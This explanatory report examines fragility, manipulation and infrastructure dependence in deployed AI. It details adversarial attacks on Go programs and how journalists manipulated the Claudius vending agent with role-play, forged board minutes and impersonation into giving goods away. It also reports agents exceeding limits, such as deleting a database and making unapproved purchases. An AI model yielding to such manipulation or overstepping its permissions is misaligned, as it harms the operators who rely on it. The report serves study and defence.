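# Fragility, human manipulation and infrastructure dependence in deployed AI systems

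## What it means for an AI system to be fragile, manipulable or dependent

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that perform tasks such as reading an X-ray, answering a question in plain English or steering a car. Most current systems learned their task from examples. A deployed system is one that customers, staff or the public use, as opposed to a laboratory model. People often confuse three weaknesses of deployed systems. Fragility is a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those the system was trained or designed for. Manipulation means getting a system to act against its operator's or user's interests through inputs alone, without breaking into its software. Infrastructure dependence is a system's need for staff and for chips, power, networks, data centers and accounts that people own or run.

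A hospital program that reads CT scans can be fragile even when nobody attacks it. It may do well on images from the scanner it was trained on and badly on images from a new one. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the European Union's AI Act, lists scanner model, patient size and radiation dose among the variations such a program may have to cope with. Higham (2026), writing for the Royal Society, gives an example of manipulation using a scan of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being." After a change to the pixels that no human reader would notice, a state-of-the-art system read "not" as "now". A familiar example of dependence is a phone chatbot that stops responding when the phone loses its connection, because the model runs elsewhere.

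A system can have one of these weaknesses without the others. The scan reader is fragile, but a stranger has no easy way to feed it images. Jiang (2026), in *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture for a training program at Argonne National Laboratory, includes an exercise in which students train a toy text generator on an ordinary processor. It needs almost nothing beyond one computer, but it learned from only 28 lines of text, and its output includes "aurora trains weighs context." A sound weather-forecasting program might be neither fragile nor easy to fool, and still stop when the building loses power. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates accident from attack in a similar way, with a car that drives safely in normal conditions yet lies open to remote hacking. (Hacking of that sort is a break-in, so it isn't manipulation in the narrow sense.)

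Fragility and manipulation overlap. Higham's altered pixels work because the system is fragile to particular alterations that nobody would make by chance. Other manipulation doesn't require the system to malfunction. A program built to follow written instructions can do harm by competently following instructions that the wrong person wrote.

### How the systems work

A neural network learns its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. A network for telling cats from dogs starts with random weights, so its first answers are guesses. A training program gives it a labeled photo, compares its answer with the label, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction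 that would have made the error smaller. After enough photos, the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to combinations such as faces. Nobody chose those features, and Sanderson and Sun (2024) note in *Large Language Models explained briefly* that this makes it very hard to work out why a trained model gives exactly the output it does.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Jiang's example the text is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, with the rest spread over other tokens. Training compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the weights, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the system picks a token according to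 the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

Developers take two further steps to turn this into a chatbot. First, they lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and let the model continue the assistant's part (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). A second round of training then makes helpful and accurate continuations more likely and harmful ones less likely. Two features of this design matter for the weaknesses. Training rewards text that sounds right, and, as Jiang points out, the model has no built-in fact-checker. The model also receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document fetched from the web as tokens in one sequence.

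An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse, buy, send messages or run code. The surrounding software passes the model's text to a browser or a payment form, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again, often for many rounds. A chatbot's mistake misinforms a reader, who may catch it, but an agent can mistakenly delete a file before anyone has looked.

The weights are a file that people can copy to other machines. The money goes to compute, the chips and machine time used to train or run a model. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Afterwards, every question travels over a network to a data center, where chips loaded with the weights calculate the answer. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack there holds 72 of these chips, stands a little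 over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. The rack gives off so much heat that it needs liquid cooling. If the main power supply fails, backup generators, usually diesel, take over.

A data center can be far from its users because distance adds little delay. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand words. Companies therefore build where they can get power. Epoch AI counts 99 major sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, compared with a peak demand of 11 gigawatts for New York City.

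Dependence on infrastructure gives developers more control when the weights stay on their own machines, because they can then withdraw the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall them after that. The downloaded copies still need chips and electricity, but these no longer come from the developer.

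### Average and worst case

Developers usually report a system's average accuracy. Suppose a customer-service system handles 99.9% of requests correctly. Someone who sends it ten requests a day will see an error about once every hundred days, but a company that receives a million requests a day will get about a thousand errors daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that, for the same reason, a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

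The 99.9% figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Every request might have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, or one request in a thousand might fail every time while the rest never do. A casual user would not notice the difference, but an attacker would. Knowing about a past failure doesn't help the attacker cause another if every request is equally likely to fail. But if certain requests always fail, a script that sends requests at random has a 63% chance of finding one within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. The attacker can then reuse that request or post it online, and it will fail every time, even though the system is still 99.9% accurate over the full range of requests.

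Language models fall in between because they pick their output partly at random. If an input produces the forbidden output only 30% of the time, someone who tries it ten times still has a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also study the system, or train a second program to look for its mistakes, rather than searching at random.

Part of the problem comes from ordinary training, which reduces average error but produces models that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes as accurate yet brittle. The usual remedy, adversarial training, looks for the small change to each example that does the most damage and trains the model on the changed version. This makes the model more robust but also overly conservative. Other defenses have drawbacks too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit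 FAR.AI, cites a defended image-recognition system that classified 74% of ordinary images correctly, when the best model of any kind reached 91%. The defended system's accuracy fell to 43% under small worst-case changes to the images.

Averages also hide fragility that involves no attacker. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with ordinary disturbances rather than deliberate attacks. They gave customer-service and web-research tasks to 15 models released over about two years. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Their robustness score is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools broke or formats changed. Rewording did more damage, and many models still lost accuracy over differences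 like "cancel my subscription" versus "end my plan". Overall reliability rose only slightly over the period, even as accuracy climbed. The study covers two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, so its results may not apply to every agent.

### Operators and outsiders

Whether a weakness gives people control over an AI system depends on who they are. The operator, the company or agency that runs the system, writes its standing instructions, decides which tools it may use, and can replace it or shut it off. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats this kind of control as something to measure by whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. An outsider can influence the system only through its inputs, such as a message, a web page or a sticker on a road sign.

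When an outsider manipulates an AI system, the operator usually loses control of it, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into an absurd discount. Operators don't need a system to be fragile to control it. A robust system with a working off switch is easier to control than a fragile one without. Because AI systems depend on infrastructure, other parties may also be able to stop them, including the cloud provider, the power company and the government. They might do so by accident, and they don't necessarily share the operator's aims or the public's.

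### Two opposite inferences

Vulnerability to attack is a poor measure of how capable an AI system is. Some people find a system's weaknesses reassuring, reasoning that if people can outwit it, confuse it or cut its power, it will not get far against them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a version of this view, in which vulnerability to attack shows that current systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence" and truly transformative AI is probably decades away. FAR.AI found that plausible in 2023 but was deeply uncertain. Later evidence counts strongly against it, since by 2025 models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems even though attackers could still get past their safeguards.

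The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a more careful reassurance, judging that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control permanently. Fragility is only part of that lack of capability. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, and it added that systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

Others are alarmed by the same weaknesses because anyone can exploit them, including people with bad aims. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* gives the examples of a little graffiti that fools a driverless car and colored spectacles that defeat face recognition. Developers also often build on other companies' models and inherit their flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that human experts and attack programs can consistently get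 around the safeguards of leading systems, although developers have greatly raised the effort it takes. FAR.AI adds that developers use AI systems to train and check other AI systems, so the system being checked can exploit a weakness in the checker, just as people can.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may not immediately need models that withstand attack, since defenses are costly and other design choices can remove the risk. Their argument applies well to the CT reader behind the hospital's locked doors, but not to a chatbot open to the whole internet.

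A weakness in an AI system is reassuring only if the right people can use it when they need to and it survives the next round of improvements, and it is alarming only if attackers have access and something to gain. This report tests these conditions in eight cases: Go programs, an AI-run shop, chatbots that read the web, AI agents, chatbot safety filters, robotaxis, data centers, and attempts to build an off switch.

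### What counts as evidence

An incident shows that a failure can happen in real use and what harm it did. Rabanser and colleagues cite three incidents as failures of reliability, with no attacker involved: a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot advised businesses to break the law. Incidents are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because uneventful sessions don't make the news and the companies hold the logs.

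In a field trial, people give a system real work and observe what it does. The customers or traffic are real, which a laboratory cannot fully reproduce, but the trial may cover only one shop or one city, and staff may step in before a mistake has its full effect.

Controlled experiments can change one thing at a time and count the results, but they can also apply far more pressure than everyday use does. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition that turned up more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. This is strong evidence that determined people can beat the safeguards, though weak evidence of how many people are trying or what harm they do. Tests can also make a system look better than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how results before release do not reliably predict a system's performance or risks in the real world.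 Developers also keep changing their products, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

Official inquiries can sometimes compel a company to hand over logs and answer questions, which no outside researcher can do. But they are slow and usually look at a single event. They may also leave the technical cause unexplained, for example when they find only that a company broke a reporting rule.

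## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

Go programs play far better than people, and their weaknesses are unusually easy to measure because researchers can play thousands of games against an unchanged copy and count the wins. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five, and later programs became much stronger. One of them is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019. Anyone can download it, and professionals and enthusiasts practice against it and use it to analyze their games. In 2022 researchers trained another program that beats KataGo almost every time, even though it loses to amateurs.

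### The rules and the program

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are on the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever holds more of the board wins.

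KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. One is a probability for each possible next move, and the other is an estimate of who will win. The network alone plays at about the level of a weak professional, by the estimate of Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Most of KataGo's strength beyond that comes from tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and averages the new estimate into every position along the line. At each of its own turns on the way down, it follows the move with the highest value of

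average estimate + α × move probability × √N / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the mirror image of the formula and follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. The search therefore mostly explores moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well, and occasionally tries the rest. Each pass down the tree is a visit, and KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

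KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Training adjusted its network to bring its move probabilities closer to the results of its search and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual result. Its training data therefore consist almost entirely of positions that arise when the program plays itself.

### Training an opponent to exploit KataGo

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that is trained to exploit one opponent's mistakes rather than to play well in general. Wang and colleagues produced one by training a new program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

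The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, they moved on to later versions, and then to KataGo with deeper search.

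Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, an area counts for a player only if no enemy stones remain in it, so KataGo got no points for most of what it had surrounded. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. KataGo had trained on the computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its settings for human-style play, which is evidence against the suspicion some had that it was merely following human custom.

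This attack was easy to stop. It failed once KataGo used 32 or more search visits per move, and a hand-written rule against passing too early made the adversary lose all 1,000 test games. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in some positions where passing is the right choice because whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions.

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. Training used 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of KataGo's training compute, but the adversary was already winning 94% of its games at 4,096 visits when it had used only 7.6%. The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group and then capturing it.

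### A game with a cyclic group

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze move by move, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary plays White. White opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in Black's place would also have a large advantage.

At move 20 White begins a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges and lets Black dominate the center. From move 74 White uses the "dead" stones as the core of a trap. Black's stones wrap around them and connect to form a ring, which White surrounds over more than 100 moves.

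Black can still save the ring with a move that someone who had played Go for only a few months might find, and would then win by a huge margin. KataGo plays elsewhere, and with move 189 White makes the capture unavoidable. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black cannot make up the loss. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

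Wu hypothesizes that the network works out a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network cannot detect that it has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this hypothesis. They changed the color of one stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

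Search gives limited protection because it relies on the same network to choose which lines to follow and to judge the positions they reach. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to follow the line in which White captures it. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well beyond any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at 10 million. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but the adversary had also learned to set deeper traps. In the adversary's wins at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six at low search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

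### Beaten by a program that amateurs beat

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still choosing its moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

People did much better with the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, the team's page of game records, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. The ring attack also worked in the other game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a top human to beat practically anyone.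 Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

The adversary itself is a weak player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers also put it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Game theorists call this pattern non-transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors has it too. It breaks the assumption, which rating systems depend on, that if A reliably beats B and B reliably beats C, then A will beat C. The Elo system gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. KataGo at 512 visits rates more than 600 points above the top human, so Elo predicts that the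 top human would win about 3% of games against it and a beginner almost none. No set of ratings can fit a beginner-level program that wins 97% of its games against KataGo.

There were good reasons to expect otherwise, since earlier work had argued that such circles fade in real games as players improve, and idealized forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real self-play covers only a tiny part of a game with roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and two copies of KataGo rarely build rings. KataGo's rating reflects its play against opponents who are trying to play good Go. It is very weak evidence of how KataGo will do against an opponent willing to play badly for 180 moves to set up one capture.

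### Attempts to fix it

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours choosing positions with ring-shaped groups and had 0.08% of the self-play games start from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This form of adversarial training worked against the original attack, and by May 2023 the adversary won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board.

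Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others more thoroughly. They call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and consistently do substantially better. Their second measure is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at a given rate. For a 50% win rate, this can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, since a copy of the program would win half its games. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defense that stops only earlier attacks isn't much use.

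| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
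| After nine rounds of attack and defense | New ring variant | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was a new discovery, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, apparently to capture one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so the adversary gets an extra move and a group that had been dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the forbidden moves. Deeper search weakens the gift attack much more than it weakens the ring attacks. Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to the training in February 2024, but the researchers still produced another ring attack, with a larger and longer ring than the original, that beat the May 2024 network.

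For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on, given a moderate amount of search. But the last adversary still beat the last KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which had never trained against the intermediate versions, did well at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096, so the defense did offer some protection. It also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play, as the original won 66% of games against the hardened version.

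The third defense replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and this seemed a likely cause of the trouble with large rings. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. It lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary when playing at 512 visits, and 78% to a version trained further against it when playing at 65,536 visits. Most of the 467% in the table is compute used to train the original adversary. The further training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program. The flaw therefore does not depend on a convolutional design, which leaves self-play as a likely cause.

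None of the defended programs was human-robust. An amateur could beat most of the ring attacks by first capturing the small group inside the ring, and the new variant in the table by not filling their own last liberty. The defenses did make attacks require more compute. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary had passed that rate against the older KataGo after about 1,200.

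In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find attacks with less compute. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. Attack-and-defense training has had more encouraging results in other settings. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against an attacker that kept learning became steadily more robust on tests they had not trained on.

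### The position in 2025 and 2026

A mixed design has done better than the pure transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024; conference version 2025) combines convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used Wang and colleagues' existing adversary. KataGo's early repair had stopped that adversary completely and still failed against a retrained one.

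KataGo has also been moving toward transformers. The release notes in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list experimental support for training them. They also describe an optional feature, added in October 2025, for users who find a good move that KataGo missed. When the user steps back to an earlier position, the search is more likely to find the move there too. The notes from April 2025 to May 2026 list no specific fix for ring-shaped groups. KataGo has since released a transformer network. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the network gives much stronger analysis and misreads complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against ring attacks. The new network may well resist the old adversary, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason to doubt that changing the design alone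 will stop a new one.

### How much the Go result shows

Go is one narrow game, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should in some ways be easier to defend than most tasks. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can choose only among legal moves, and because the aim is to beat an opponent, resisting attack shouldn't conflict with doing the job well. Evidence from other games is more limited. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that programs trained by self-play in small versions of poker and other games were also brittle, but the attacker could take away some of the victim's available moves, which no ordinary opponent can do. Programs trained by other methods, which neither Go team tested, have beaten professionals at poker and might be harder to exploit.

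The attacker also had advantages that most opponents lack. It could query KataGo's network without limit, the network never changed, and training took thousands of GPU-days. A system would be harder to attack this way if its operator kept it private, limited queries and updated it often. Secrecy offers less protection once a machine has found the trick, because people can learn it. Pelrine needed only the game records to do so, and people then used the same idea against programs to which they had no special access.

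Finally, ordinary opponents had never run into the problem. The flaw hardly matters to someone using KataGo to review a game, because ring-shaped groups seldom arise by accident. Some Go programmers already knew that programs misjudged these groups, but nobody had shown that an opponent could produce one in game after game. Many strong players had used KataGo in the three years or so that it had been public, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. That record was good evidence about normal play, but it gave little indication of how KataGo would do against someone trying to make it lose.

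## An AI shopkeeper that customers talked into losses

In Project Vend, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had Claude run a small shop with real goods and real money, first in its San Francisco office and later in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Many of the customers used social engineering, which means tricking or pressuring whoever guards something valuable instead of breaking in. They needed only a chat app, whereas the researchers who beat KataGo needed a purpose-built program and thousands of GPU-days of training.

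### The first shop

The first shop, in 2025, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built the system and restocked the shelves. The agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius. It decided what to stock and set the prices at the checkout. It could also search the web, chat with customers on the workplace app Slack, and email Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

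Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much easier to manipulate on price. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes and then into lowering earlier quotes to match. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

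Other losses didn't require trickery. One employee's lighthearted request for a tungsten cube started a craze, and Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost. Selling them for less than it had paid caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On April 1 it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Because Claudius was fragile as well as easy to manipulate, we can't tell from the shop's results how much of the loss came from manipulation.

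### Better tools and an AI boss

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting either. It still had to go through a person to buy anything. A second agent took over T-shirts and other custom merchandise, and a third, named Seymour Cash, became chief executive. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it.

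The business began to make money. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic opened more machines in New York and London. However, it is doubtful how much Seymour Cash contributed. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

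Anthropic thinks the compulsory research helped more than the supervisor. The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so the profit figures don't show their separate effects. The customers, who were employees, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Customers moved on to other tricks, against which Anthropic had added no new defenses. When Claudius held a vote on what to call the new chief executive, one person claimed to have the backing of Tim Cook, then head of Apple, and every Apple employee. Claudius credited that person's suggestion with 164,000 votes, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson recalled in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to step in and restore Seymour Cash.

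### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic extended the test to people it didn't employ. For three weeks Claudius ran a cabinet and a refrigerator in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. Joanna Stern, who wrote the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), stocked the shelves and logged their contents. The cabinet had no locks or sensors, so Claudius's only information came from what people typed in the chat or tapped on the checkout screen.

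The journalists first tried the older setup, with Sonnet 3.7 and no supervisor. Stern had to approve every purchase. While a handful of colleagues were in the chat, Claudius stuck to its rules. It refused to buy a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and explained why it could not sell cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages back and forth, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour event when everything would be free.

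Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, got the two hours extended indefinitely. He told Claudius that it was violating a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it agreed to buy the PlayStation for "marketing purposes", along with a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

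After a week the newsroom switched to the newer setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without asking anyone. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun and joy for the paper's employees. Long also forged board meeting notes that named people in the chat as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's authority to approve decisions and had halted all for-profit sales.

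At first, Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and called them attempted fraud. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to accept any orders based on them until one of four named colleagues confirmed the meeting. After further discussion, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, after which everything was free again.

The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which recovered part of the money, and its headline put the final loss at hundreds of dollars.

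### Why the defenses gave way

Claudius had no independent way to check who was writing to it or whether a document was real. A human cashier who doubted a memo could call head office, but Claudius could only ask in the chat where the forgery had appeared, and the people there might be part of the prank. Seymour Cash's four acceptable witnesses included a "Rob" and a "Joanna", apparently Barry, who had invented the compliance rule, and Stern.

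By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven office vending machines, and its software identified Slack users to its AI agents only by name. People created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The sale fell through because a person still had to place the final order. Ordinary software can prevent this kind of impersonation by attaching a unique account number to each message, but it can't establish whether what the account holder writes is true. Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages and files that an agent reads.

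Training chatbots to be helpful adds to the problem, because a helpful chatbot tends to say yes when a customer asks for a discount. Anthropic suspects that this caused many of Claudius's bad decisions. Andon Labs had tried six models by then and found all its agents far too eager to please. During a "happy hour", one of them offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the buyer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent consulted Andon Labs and canceled the orders. Andon Labs has found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often works, which suggests that the agents could do the arithmetic but gave too much weight to the latest customer's wishes.

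Anthropic and Andon Labs also think the length of the newsroom conversations may have contributed. The context window held only a few lines about making a profit alongside days of haggling, and the model can lose track of its goals as the window fills up. This is plausible, but the newsroom trial didn't test it separately. The persistence of 70 people might also explain what happened, even if the model was no easier to persuade at the hundredth message than at the first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such flaws, added that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one the public uses.

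A supervisor helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the agent it supervises. A trick that has an independent one-in-ten chance of fooling each of two agents will fool both only one time in a hundred, but the supervisor adds no protection if whatever fools the first agent always fools the second. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for the following January, both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

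The two agents also made each other more lenient. Petersson's co-founder, Axel Backlund, said Seymour Cash would start out strict, then agree to an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. Petersson guesses that both were still helpful assistants underneath, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out. Some nights they chatted until morning, and their messages drifted from business to "eternal transcendence".

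Both agents had recognized the forged board notes as fraud, so better fraud detection would not have been enough. They lacked a rule that further argument could not change. The operator could have put such a rule in the surrounding software, for example by letting only its own verified account suspend the supervisor or set all prices to zero.

### Whether newer models do better

The closest thing to a rerun came in 2026, when about 25 Fortune editors and reporters, ahead of a conference the magazine was organizing, tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for attendees. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude. Vendo refused requests for firearms, marijuana and edible insects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that one editor had Claude forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named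 senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

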